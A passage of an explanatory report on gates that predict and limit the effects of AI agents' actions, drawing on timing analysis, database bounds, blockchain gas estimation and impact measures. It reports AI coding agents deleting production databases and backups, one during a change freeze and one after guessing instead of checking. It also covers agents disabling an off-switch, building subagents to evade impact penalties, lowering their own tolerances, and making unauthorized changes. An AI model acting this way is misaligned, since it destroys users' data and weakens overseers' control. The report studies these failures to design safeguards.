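However, the figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The general formula has a third parameter, which is 0 in the simplest version. If it is 0.1 instead, the time for 1 in a billion rises from 70.7 to about 119 milliseconds. With 100 block maxima, the standard error of this parameter is about 0.07, so the two values would be hard to tell apart from the data. A program that always stops has a longest possible time, which rules out an endless heavy tail, but that time may be far longer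 than any measured time.

The method also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the tests represent the conditions in actual use. Critics doubt all three. One run leaves data in the cache that affects the next, and inputs from a vehicle's sensors don't arrive like random draws. The third is the most serious problem. If an error-handling routine takes 40 milliseconds and never runs in the tests, a curve fitted to the results won't account for it. The same is true if a later update puts a more demanding program on a neighboring core.

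Some researchers have proposed processors with randomized caches, so that running times behave more like random draws. This helps with independence but not with untested paths. Gebhard also lists random cache replacement among the features that cause timing anomalies, and Binder (2023) warns that these anomalies endanger every method of timing analysis, including probabilistic ones.

Measurement can also make estimates too high. Wegener describes methods that measure short pieces of a program and add up the longest time for each. Suppose one memory access in ten has a long delay. Over many test runs, almost every access will be delayed at least once, so the total will include a delay for nearly all of them, about ten times as many as in a typical run.

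This approach has the same weakness as other statistical predictions when used to gate an AI agent's actions. A "1 in a billion" figure based on a few thousand runs depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

### A tight budget with a fallback

In 2007, Steve Vestal proposed scheduling tasks using more than one estimate of each task's worst-case running time. Guarantees for more critical tasks have to use more conservative estimates, while less critical tasks can rely on lower ones, such as the longest measured time. Later versions of this approach, known as mixed-criticality scheduling, specify what the system does if a critical task exceeds its lower estimate.

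Suppose a braking task and a logging task are both scheduled to run every 10 milliseconds. Braking normally takes at most 3 milliseconds, but its proven bound is 8. Logging takes up to 5. Always reserving 8 milliseconds for braking would leave too little time for logging, because the two could need 13. Instead, the system runs braking first and reserves 3 milliseconds for it. If braking takes longer, the system skips logging in that round so that braking can use up to 8 milliseconds.

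The loose bound still guarantees that the brakes work, but the system has to skip less important work only on the rare occasions when a task overruns. This seems the most promising way to make a loose bound useful. An operator could give an agent's deletion a normal budget of 1,000 rows and keep a backup of all 50,000. If the deletion exceeds 1,000 rows, the database stops it and reverses the changes, and the backup covers the worst case. This approach requires a safe fallback, such as skipping a round of logging, so it wouldn't work for sending an email, which can't be taken back.

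### Bounds for databases and smart contracts

Leis and colleagues note that ordinary database estimates are often closer to the truth than bounds such as those from SafeBound and LpBound. One reason is that estimates and bounds make opposite assumptions about correlation.

Suppose a database table lists a million cars, of which 10% are Hondas, 10% are red and 10% are in Ohio. An ordinary query optimizer assumes these conditions are independent and estimates that there are 1,000 red Hondas in Ohio. But if the database stores only the three percentages, the lowest upper bound guaranteed to hold is 100,000, because every Honda could be red and in Ohio. That bound is 100 times too high if the conditions are in fact independent. If every Honda is red and in Ohio, the bound is exact and the optimizer's estimate is 100 times too low.

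Joins have the same problem. In the earlier example of a ten-table join, the same customer had the most rows in every table, so the bound would be almost exact, while the ordinary estimate was 29 times too low. If each customer's row counts were independent across tables, the ordinary estimate would be right on average, and the bound would be 29 times too high.

Leis and colleagues suggest combining bounds with ordinary estimators, using the bounds to catch the estimators' largest errors. An upper bound can catch only overestimates, because an estimate that is much too low is still below the bound. A gate should therefore use the bound to decide which actions to block, and the ordinary estimate only to choose which blocked actions to examine first.

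Smart contracts, the small programs that run on Ethereum, are easier to analyze because each instruction uses a published amount of gas, Ethereum's unit of computational work. GASTAP, a static tool by Elvira Albert and colleagues, derives upper bounds on the gas that a contract's public functions use. The bound can be a fixed number if a function has no loops, but for a function that goes through a list, it is a formula that depends on the list's length.

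It can still be uncertain how much gas an operation will use. Storing a value in a new place uses 22,100 gas, while changing an existing value typically uses 5,000. If a tool can't tell which applies to ten storage operations, it has to allow 221,000 gas when they may need only 50,000, or 4.4 times as much. This matters little for a sender with enough currency, because the network returns the unused gas. But if a function calls another contract whose code isn't known until the transaction runs, the only certain bound is the gas that the caller makes available. A similar problem arises when an AI agent calls an outside service.

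### Which of an agent's actions have usable bounds

The examples so far suggest the following bounds for an agent's actions.

| Action | Provable bound on the direct effect | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one database record by its ID | One record, plus any linked records | Yes |
| Delete the records that meet a condition | The number of matching records, plus linked ones | Yes, if the gate can count them first |
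| Delete a named file | That file | Yes |
| Run a script that the agent has written | Everything the script has permission to change | Only with narrow permissions |
| Send an email | The number of recipients | Yes for the number, but not for the consequences |
| Make a payment | The amount in the request, or the balance of a prepaid account | Yes, if the service enforces it |
| Call an outside service with unknown effects | Everything the agent's account there can do | Rarely |

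Loose bounds are not the main problem for many of these actions. Suppose the gate must stop deletions of 10,000 or more records. If its bounds are 4.7 times too high, as they are for libquantum, it wrongly blocks deletions of between about 2,100 and 10,000 records. Even if they are 29 times too high, deletions of up to about 340 records still pass, so the gate would rarely block an agent that usually deletes a few records at a time.

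Scripts and outside services are much harder to bound tightly, because their bound may be everything the agent can reach. How much useful work the gate blocks depends mainly on how often the agent needs such actions, and a small share is enough to disrupt many tasks. If 5% of calls have no usable bound and these calls are spread randomly, about 64% of 20-call tasks will include at least one blocked call. At 1%, about 18% will. Waghmare and Sufi's approval rules, which are similarly cautious about unknown tools, would have interrupted about 85% of successful harmless runs.

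An operator can reduce these interruptions by limiting what a script can reach. If a script runs in an isolated environment with no network access and a copy of a folder of 200 files, it can destroy at most those 200 copies. As long as the isolation holds, the gate has a tight bound without analyzing the script. An agent that mainly writes and tests software could do much of its work this way. But it can't publish the software, pay a supplier or change a live server without leaving the isolated environment, so the gate would still have to block or refer many of the actions that matter most.

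## Whether the estimate still holds when the action runs

The gate estimates an action's effects from the system's current state, but the action may run seconds or hours later. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the records of all customers who have been inactive for a year, and the gate correctly counts 300 matching records. While the proposal waits for approval, a nightly job repairs a faulty date column, and 8,000 more customers now count as inactive. Once approved, the same command deletes 8,300 records.

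Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to AI agents that read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it couldn't have changed. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the defenses in *Mind the Gap* reduced such flaws only from 12% to 8% of agent runs.

Blockchains provide much better measurements, because researchers can rerun a past transaction on an earlier state and compare the results.

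### How a node estimates gas

Geth, a program for running Ethereum nodes, estimates gas by trial and error. It runs the transaction repeatedly on the current state, without adding it to the blockchain, to find the smallest gas limit at which the run succeeds (Cabral, Antonino and Sampaio, 2025, *Demystification and Near-perfect Estimation of Minimum Gas Limit and Gas Used*).

Suppose a transaction needs a gas limit of 60,000. The node first runs it with the highest limit that the block and the sender's balance allow, say 30 million. That run succeeds, so the node tries a limit halfway between 30 million and 21,000, the minimum for any transaction, and keeps halving the range. Finding the exact figure takes about 25 runs. One version of Geth saves time by accepting a result up to 1.5% too high, according to pkg.go.dev's *gasestimator* (2024).

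A single run wouldn't be enough to set the gas limit, because a transaction often needs a higher limit than the gas it ends up using. For example, clearing a stored value earns a refund of 4,800 gas, but the network applies the refund only at the end, so the limit has to cover all the gas used before then.

Calls between contracts also raise the limit. A contract can pass at most 63/64 of its remaining gas to a contract it calls. If the inner contract needs 630,000 gas, the outer one must have 640,000 left when it makes the call, even if it hardly uses the other 10,000. The search normally allows for this because it tests the whole transaction. But some contracts keep running when an inner call fails. The node then counts the run as a success and may return a limit that is too low for the inner call, so the transaction completes without doing what the sender wanted.

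The search can also return a gas limit far higher than needed. Cabral and colleagues wrote a contract that fails if it has between 30,000 and 20 million gas left. A limit of 21,275 is enough, but the search never tries such low values and returns 20,021,255. They note that most real contracts have no such range where they fail.

### How quickly estimates go out of date

Even a perfect search finds the right gas limit only for the state in which the node ran the transaction. For example, if another transaction clears a stored value that this one was going to overwrite, the estimate is typically 17,100 gas too low, because writing to an empty slot uses more gas. The gas needed can also depend on the time. A contract that updates its interest rates once an hour does more work for the first user of each hour than for the second.

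Cabral and colleagues measured how accurate earlier estimates were when the transactions ran, using 38,174 transactions from 2022. About 87% used instructions that read the remaining gas or block data such as the time. For these, an estimate made six blocks before the transaction had a median error of zero, but the mean error was 7%, with a standard deviation of 49%. For the other transactions, the mean error was still below 1% after 11 blocks. These figures exclude transactions for which any of the compared estimators gave no result.

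The simulation was much more accurate than a purely statistical method, which averaged the gas used by the last ten calls to the same function and had a median error of 19% and a mean error of 37% for the first group. Cabral and colleagues call simulation "near-perfect" for up to 11 blocks. That is fair for the typical transaction, but simulation's median error of zero and mean of 7% imply that a minority of estimates were badly wrong.

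Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, made a much larger comparison, using about 19 million transactions on Ethereum and 22 million on Base from September 2025. They estimated each transaction's gas from up to 21 earlier states. The oldest states were about four minutes old on Ethereum and 40 seconds old on Base, which adds blocks faster. They also compared the values each transaction stored when it ran with those it would have stored if it had run on an earlier state.

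| | Ethereum | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions whose gas estimate varied | 13.9% | 46.0% |
| Variation in the estimate, median | 0% | 0% |
| Variation in the estimate, 99th percentile | 14.8% | 139.7% |
| Stored values that matched, using the state just before the block | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Stored values that matched, using the state 20 blocks earlier | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Variation here is the standard deviation of a transaction's estimates divided by their mean. The last two rows are averages over transactions and count only places where both runs stored something.

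The effects of a transaction seem much harder to predict than its gas. On Ethereum, the gas estimate stayed the same for 86% of transactions, but about a fifth of the stored values differed even when the simulation used the newest state available before the block. Many of these differences must be harmless. If Ann and Ben both pay the same shop, the shop's balance after Ann's payment depends on whether Ben paid first, but this doesn't matter to Ann. A gate should therefore predict only the parts of the resulting state that matter to its owner.

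Drift also depends on the type of action. On Base, gas estimates varied for more than half of the transactions involving financial applications, but for almost no simple transfers. An operator could use such figures to decide which checks must be repeated just before the action runs. For example, a gate that checks the number of rows in an archive nobody edits can probably use the previous day's count.

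### Buffers and the failures that remain

Wallets usually add a buffer to the estimate. Sky Mavis' *Estimate gas*, documentation for the Ronin network, says gas limits there are typically 1.5 or 2 times the estimate.

With such buffers, few transactions run out of gas. In a random sample of 20,000 Ethereum transactions that failed from June 2024 to March 2025, 12.1% had run out (Eshghie, Mazura and Bartel, *RAVEN*, 2025). According to Category Labs' *Setting your Gas Limit on Monad* (2026), 0.9% of all Ethereum transactions failed in one week of January 2026. If 12.1% of those failures were also due to gas, about 1 transaction in 1,000 ran out that week.

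This low rate is partly due to very generous limits. Unused gas costs an Ethereum user nothing. Category Labs found that the median transaction, weighted by gas limit, left 55% of its limit unused. Monad, a blockchain that Category Labs develops, charges for the whole limit. There the median was 25%, and 0.58% of transactions ran out of gas.

Category Labs also calculated how often estimates on Monad would have been too low with different buffers.

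| Buffer | Estimate 0.4 seconds old | Estimate 12 seconds old |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| 7.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The gains from enlarging the buffer soon shrink. With a 50% buffer, the failure rate was still roughly 0.6%. A gate's safety margin has the same limitation when a few errors are very large.

A more efficient method sets the buffer separately for each function of each contract, at the largest shortfall in the previous six hours. It left 12–19% of the gas unused, compared with 33–34% for the fixed 50% buffer, at a similar failure rate. A gate could likewise use wide margins only for types of action whose effects tend to drift. But the method needs recent history, so it uses a fixed buffer for functions that few people have used.

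Some simulations also succeed without doing anything. For 202 combinations of contract and function on Base, Category Labs found that transactions run on an older state often completed without making the intended changes, and the gas estimate was less than two thirds of the later one. A gate that checked only whether the simulation succeeded could not have predicted what these transactions later did.

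### Wallet previews

Most people can't read a blockchain transaction, because it reaches their wallet as a string of encoded bytes. Many wallets therefore simulate it before the user decides whether to sign. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* explains that the wallet shows which tokens the transaction would transfer and which permissions it would grant.

This is the closest existing parallel to using a simulated outcome to decide whether to allow an agent's action, except that a person makes the final comparison. The simulator has big advantages over a language model that predicts consequences because it runs the actual program on a copy of the actual data, and the system's rules are public and exact. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes previews and simulation as "the last defensive layer before irrevocable execution".

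*Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, published by the security company ScamSniffer in January 2025, describes how a user lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. According to the report, a fraudulent website offered the user a free payment, and the user's wallet simulated the transaction and showed that they would receive a tiny amount of ether. The site's operators then changed the contract's state. The user signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet. SC Media reports matching figures but took them from ScamSniffer, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

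The preview was apparently correct when the wallet made it. A more accurate simulator would have shown the same tiny payment, because the contract would have made that payment if it had run at that moment.

ScamSniffer recommends that wallets refresh previews as new blocks arrive and warn users about old ones. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a refreshed preview would probably have revealed this theft before the user signed. *TxT* (2023) describes a similar safeguard, in which the user checks whether others have changed the contract's state since the preview. But these checks end when the user sends the transaction, and another transaction can still run first. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested ten wallets and security tools and found that the previews from all ten could be wrong for this reason.

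### Drift, faulty simulators and opponents

A preview can fail because the system changes innocently before the action runs, because the simulator differs from the real system, or because an opponent deliberately makes the preview differ from the real run. These causes call for different remedies.

Innocent drift happens when other people use the same system for their own purposes. An operator can measure how often it happens and how large it is, as Heimbach and Babel did, then shorten the delay or widen the margin. Last month's statistics are a reasonable guide to next month's drift if people use the system in much the same way.

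Shortening the delay doesn't help if the simulator is wrong, because each new simulation repeats the mistake. *WalletProbe* found that two wallets used default values for details that a simulator can't know in advance, so a contract could behave differently in the preview and on the blockchain. After the researchers reported this, both wallets stopped showing previews for transactions that depend on such details. Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, also lists randomness as a reason outcomes differ.

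An agent's test environment can easily have this problem. If the real database deletes linked orders along with each customer and the test copy doesn't, the simulation will show 300 deletions no matter how recent the copy is. An operator can find such differences by regularly comparing simulated results with real ones, at least for actions common enough to compare.

Many wallets also get their simulations from outside services, and a compromised service could show a harmless result for a harmful transaction. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* proposes that the wallet check the data against cryptographic proofs and several independent nodes, then simulate the transaction on the user's device. According to the paper, this doesn't prevent changes after the simulation, or contracts that behave differently when they really run.

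Statistics about drift are almost useless against an opponent. A change that occurs by chance in 1 of 10,000 transactions will occur every time if someone can cause it at will and profits from it. The opponent will also choose when the change happens and how large it is. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *False Prophets* that attackers can manipulate world models into making wrong predictions that mislead the AI agents relying on them.

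It can be hard to tell whether an action failed by chance or because someone made it fail. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) studies a prediction market that matches trades outside the blockchain and settles them on it later. Of the settlements that failed, 52.5% failed because a trader's balance was too low by then. A trader may have spent the money elsewhere, but the study found that some participants make settlements fail on purpose.

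### Making the forecast a condition

The best remedy for all three problems is to attach the expected outcome to the action as a condition. The system checks the condition when the action runs and cancels the whole action if it isn't met. If the forecast is wrong, the action is then aborted instead of producing an unexpected result.

Token exchanges on blockchains have long worked this way. Suppose Alice wants to buy token A with token B from an automated exchange that holds 75 A and 24 B. The exchange sets its price to keep the product of the two amounts constant at 75 × 24 = 1,800. If Alice pays 6 B, the exchange has 30 B and must keep 1,800 / 30 = 60 A, so she receives 15 A. These numbers follow an example in *Equal Opportunity* (2025).

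Now suppose another trader buys with 6 B just before her. The exchange then has 60 A and 30 B, and Alice's 6 B buy only

60 − 1,800 / 36 = 10 A.

Her preview showed 15, so she has lost a third of what she expected. To prevent this, she can set a tolerance. As *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) states the rule, the trade goes through only if

amount received ≥ (1 − tolerance) × amount expected.

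With a tolerance of 5%, she must receive at least 14.25 A. The exchange would give her only 10 A, so the trade aborts. She keeps her 6 B and loses only the transaction fee.

Choosing the tolerance involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing a gate's threshold. The last column shows how much another trader can spend just before Alice's trade without making it abort.

| Tolerance | Minimum received | Largest earlier purchase |
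|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.85 A | 0.13 B |
| 5% | 14.25 A | 0.69 B |
| 20% | 12 A | 3.15 B |

A low tolerance makes the trade abort after even small purchases by others, but a high one lets an opponent move the price further. According to *The Walls Have Ears* (2025), an attacker makes the most profit by buying just enough to push the victim's trade to its limit. At a 5% tolerance, the attacker spends 0.69 B on 2.10 A, Alice receives exactly 14.25 A, and the attacker sells the 2.10 A for 1.06 B, making 0.37 B before fees. If opponents are watching, Alice should therefore expect to lose the full 5%, however small the usual drift is, but she can't lose more than that.

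A similar condition, that the wallet's balance must not fall by more than the fee, could have protected the victim of the January 2025 theft. Ordinary accounts can't enforce such a condition, but accounts that are themselves programs can. In the discussion of *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a reader suggests running checks before and after each transaction. The authors agree that changes after the simulation call for protection during execution, and say they are using their method with accounts that are programs.

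For the agent that deletes inactive customers, the gate could run the command in a database transaction and commit only if it deletes at most 330 rows, 10% more than the forecast. The deletion of 8,300 customers would abort, whereas a fixed limit that stops only deletions of 10,000 or more would have let it through. Nobody has to trust the forecast for it to be useful here, because it provides a much tighter limit than the largest tolerable harm would.

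A stricter condition is that the data involved has not changed since the check. This works well for a file that only the agent edits. In a busy database, it would cause many unnecessary aborts. For example, it would abort a deletion because somebody had changed a customer's phone number, even if that didn't affect how many rows the command deletes.

Aborting an action has drawbacks too. Of the failed Ethereum transactions that Eshghie and colleagues examined, 61.1% had stopped at a condition in a contract, five times as many as had run out of gas. They identified 19 kinds of condition, including minimum amounts set by the user. A failure of this kind may prevent a loss or may only be a nuisance, and the total doesn't separate the two. An opponent who can't profit from a trade may still be able to make it fail.

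### What a condition can't express

A condition limits how far the result can differ from the forecast, but it can't correct a bad forecast. If the other trader buys before Alice's preview, her wallet will predict 10 A and set the minimum at 9.5. The trade will meet the condition, even though she will pay 50% more per token than she would have a minute earlier. To catch this, she needs to compare the price with another source, such as another exchange.

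The system must also be able to measure the result when the action runs. It can count the tokens Alice receives, but it can't tell whether they will be worth anything tomorrow. Some actions do harm without changing anything the condition covers. If a user gives another program permission to spend tokens, the user's balance stays the same until that program takes them. A condition on the balance would not block the permission, so the user needs a separate condition on permissions. Harm through any other effect that nobody thought to include would also go unblocked.

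The check and the action must also form a single step that the system can cancel. If an agent first requests the account balance from a payment service and then sends a payment, the balance can change between the two requests. The service can prevent this by accepting a request such as "pay only if at least $5,000 remains afterwards", but the agent's developer can't add that feature from outside. Without it, checking the balance again just before paying leaves less time for a change but can't rule one out.

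Finally, the tolerance, like a gate's threshold, must be outside the agent's control. Otherwise, an agent whose trades keep aborting may find that they succeed once it lowers the minimum to zero.

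## Whether harm can be estimated the way rows, cycles and gas are

Rows, cycles and gas each have a unit and a true value that anyone can measure after the run. Researchers can therefore calculate a q-error for a query optimizer, and engineers can correct an estimator that is usually too low. The owner of a gate wants to limit harm, which has no agreed unit. An owner has to choose how many deleted photos are as bad as one leaked password, and two owners may choose very different numbers. Until they choose one, it makes no sense to call an estimate of harm ten times too low or to set a safety margin of 10.

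Harm also can't be read from a log after the agent acts, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which someone has to estimate. Suppose an agent shuts down a payment server for an hour and the company loses $50,000 in sales. If the server was about to charge every customer twice, the shutdown may have prevented a larger loss. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm relative to a reference action, such as a less invasive treatment that a patient could have had instead of surgery.

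### Four measurable stand-ins

A gate can instead predict something measurable that often accompanies harm. The obvious candidates all have exceptions in both directions.

| Stand-in | Harmless action that scores high | Harmful action that scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Records changed | Deleting 2 million expired login sessions | Deleting the one record of a patient's penicillin allergy |
| Money moved | Moving $5 million between two accounts of the same company | Replacing a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, which moves nothing until the next invoice |
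| Services affected | Restarting 200 services overnight while spare copies take over | Stopping the one service that dispatches ambulances |
| Whether the effect can be undone | Emailing a customer a receipt | Muting a hospital ward's heart alarms for ten minutes |

Deleting a single row can kill someone, even though a query that scans a billion rows may do no damage. Combining the stand-ins doesn't solve the problem. Changing the supplier's bank details scores low on all four, because it affects one record and one service, moves no money, and takes seconds to reverse. Software updates can also do more harm than they appear to. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that IT teams have been rushing to fix security flaws found by AI, and that some of the patches caused system failures.

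This limits how much a better forecast can help. Suppose the owner of the customer database measures harm in dollars, and the damage per deleted record varies from action to action with a spread of s = 1, or roughly a factor of 10. If the gate's record counts have an independent error of s = 0.3, the combined spread is

√(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.04.

The gate then needs a safety margin of about 7,700 to miss only 1 in 10,000 harmful actions. Counting the records perfectly would reduce that only to 5,200, because most of the uncertainty is about what the records are worth.

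### Three deletions

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from the development platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze Lemkin had declared on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, or about 2,400 records if each had one. A gate that only has to stop deletions of 10,000 or more records could have predicted that number perfectly and still let the command run. The freeze was a much better sign of harm than the count, because nothing should be deleted during a freeze.

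Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, describes the second case, from February 2026, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). Grigorev was setting up another website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, which keeps a state file listing the infrastructure it manages. The file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied over the old files. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. It then ran a command that destroys all the infrastructure listed in the state file.

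Grigorev expected the command to delete some duplicate resources, but it destroyed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. That number would have been alarming, but Terraform counts a database as one resource, however many rows it holds. The number of resources would have been a weak warning, because the cleanup was supposed to delete some anyway. A list of their names would have revealed the mistake. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands personally.

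In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the hosting company Railway also deleted the backups, and that PocketOS was down for 30 hours and lost months of data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and Railway's interface had no confirmation step. The agent had been working in a test environment and afterwards said it had guessed instead of checking. The call would have deleted one volume even if the agent had guessed correctly. To predict the harm, a gate would have had to look up what was on the volume and where the backups were.

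Other deletions happened for similar reasons. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a production database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a request to add one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the production database. In most of these cases, the agent's plan would have been reasonable on a different target. A world model that makes the same mistake about the target will also predict that the action is harmless.

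### How consistently people and models rate severity

People or language models can also rate how severe an action would be. Researchers can't measure how accurate these ratings are because there is no true value to compare them with, so they measure whether raters agree.

The best recent figures for agents' actions come from *AgentBoundary* (2026), in which people rated the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0 (likely severe) to 3 (certainly none). Two people gave the same risk rating 91.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% for helpfulness. But their risk ratings were within one point of each other only 91.7% of the time, so when people disagreed, they almost always differed by at least two points. In about 1 in 12 pairs of ratings, roughly speaking, one person saw a serious risk where the other saw little or none.

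Raw agreement can also look high simply because most actions are harmless. If two raters each label 90% of actions harmless at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these raters agreed 88% of the time, kappa would be 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found a similar gap when rating harm in counseling conversations. A language model and human annotators agreed on 78–87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. For agents' actions, the automatic safety rater in *SafeAgent* (2025) had a kappa of 0.51 with human annotators, lower than the 0.61 for usefulness.

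Published agreement rates may also leave out some of the hardest cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped eight samples after human annotation, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. Even when raters agree, they can be wrong. Most people would probably have given a low harm rating to deleting an unused test volume, which is what the PocketOS agent thought it was doing.

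Rating scales are particularly bad at representing rare disasters. ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark with 144 test cases, has one language model imitate the agent's tools and another rate the safety of each run from 0 to 3. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, used it to test 12 newer models and found that telling agents when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But if an agent behaved perfectly in 143 cases and caused a disaster in the other, its average safety score would fall by just 3/144, or 0.02, whether the disaster cost a thousand dollars or a billion.

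Some newer schemes use defined categories. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses three language models to sort tools into five levels. Level 1 is for read-only tools, level 4 for irreversible actions or system-level permissions, and level 5 for large-scale harm. The models are given only each tool's name and description, so a tool that deletes storage volumes gets the same level whether the volume is empty or holds a company's only copy of its data. KAIJU's integer score can have the same weakness.

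### Measuring impact without listing harms

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, so it needs no list of harms. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that a harmful side effect usually makes many other goals easier or harder to reach. Breaking a machine, for example, interferes with every goal that needs the machine.

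For an action a in state s, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent then maximizes

task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where λ sets how cautious it is, and the scale is usually the sum of the Q values for doing nothing.

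Suppose a robot can reach its destination by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck, or by walking around it. Either route earns 1 point. For simplicity, we treat each route as a single action.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty | Score with λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate | 2 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 1 − 0.67 × 14/24 = 0.61 |
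| Walk around | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 − 0.67 × 1/24 = 0.97 |

In five small grid worlds, the full version of AUP avoided every side effect that Turner and colleagues tested for. In the crate world, the robot walked around the crate although nobody had told it that crates matter, and as few as five random goals were enough to produce this behavior.

The choice of baseline matters a lot. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt will save it, collect the reward and put it back on the belt to break, because that restores the baseline. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, but this can hide delayed effects. In their example, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing in the first step,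 it can still disable the switch in the second, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250 at the discount rate used in their experiments. They fix this by simulating several steps ahead, which requires an accurate model of the world.

AUP also measures only the agent's own options. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an agent could build a second agent that has a large impact but leaves those options unchanged. In a reply on the website turntrout, Turner proposes using the agent's main goal as the auxiliary goal to prevent this. Leaks seem to be a problem too. Emailing a password to a stranger hardly changes what the agent can do, so the penalty would be small unless an auxiliary goal involved keeping the password secret.

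In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tested AUP on four tasks in a harder environment, SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. AUP reduced side effects to 28%, 39% and 63% of the usual level on three tasks, but only to about 75% on the fourth. They also varied the final value of λ on one task.

| λ | Side effects | Task reward |
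|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest setting of λ, the agent caused no side effects because it stopped moving. The method does not specify which λ corresponds to a tolerable amount of harm.

The newest test adjusts λ automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q values with scores from several overseers, such as small language models, and penalize actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default action. After each step,

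new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target),

where η is the step size. The agent thus becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one. In two text adventure games, the method came close to its target of 10% for ethical violations, with 10.9% in one game and 8.2% in the other. Without it, the rates were 21.5% and 30.0%. Rewards fell by 9% and 24%. In a grid world where the number of animals at risk changed with the seasons, an AUP agent with a fixed λ did more harm in summer than the adjustable version and stood still too much in winter.

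However, this method requires observing the loss after each action, and harm, unlike rows, cycles and gas, has no true value to observe. In the text games, a language model supplied the value by counting violations in 13 categories, with killing and trespassing counting as one each. Overman and Bayati note that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, since it becomes stricter only after harm has occurred.

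### A class instead of an amount

A gate may not need to estimate how much harm an action would do. It only has to decide whether to let the action run, and a coarse class such as "deletes live data" or "can't be undone" may be enough for that. A rule that no agent may delete production data without a person's approval would have covered all three deletions described above, with no estimate of how many rows would be lost.

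Some evidence suggests that people apply coarse classes more consistently than fine ones. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.74–0.82 on a yes-or-no label but only 0.16–0.50 on a five-point scale. The comparison is imperfect because the annotators labeled models' answers rather than actions, and the two scales measured different things. Kappa also often treats a one-point difference on a longer scale as complete disagreement.

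Software can check for some classes of harm exactly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks and uses a fixed program to determine whether they changed anything the user hadn't authorized. Across 11 models, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Because the program gives a definite answer after every run, a developer can measure how often a gate predicts that answer correctly. But the check ignores severity, so an extra calendar entry counts the same as a deleted archive.

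It is hard to judge whether an action can be undone. About half of the recovery labels that Sufi reviewed changed, though some of these changes wouldn't affect a gate that refers both "hard to recover" and "irreversible" actions to a person. The deletions also show how easily a label can be wrong. Grigorev thought the nightly backups made the database recoverable, then found that they were gone. He got the data back a day later only because Amazon's support staff found a copy that customers couldn't see. PocketOS also had backups, but the call that deleted its data deleted them too.

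But recoverability, unlike harm, can be tested in advance. Grigorev now has a program that restores the latest backup to a new database every night and checks that it can be read. An operator who does this knows each morning that the data can be recovered, as long as the agent can't also delete the backup.

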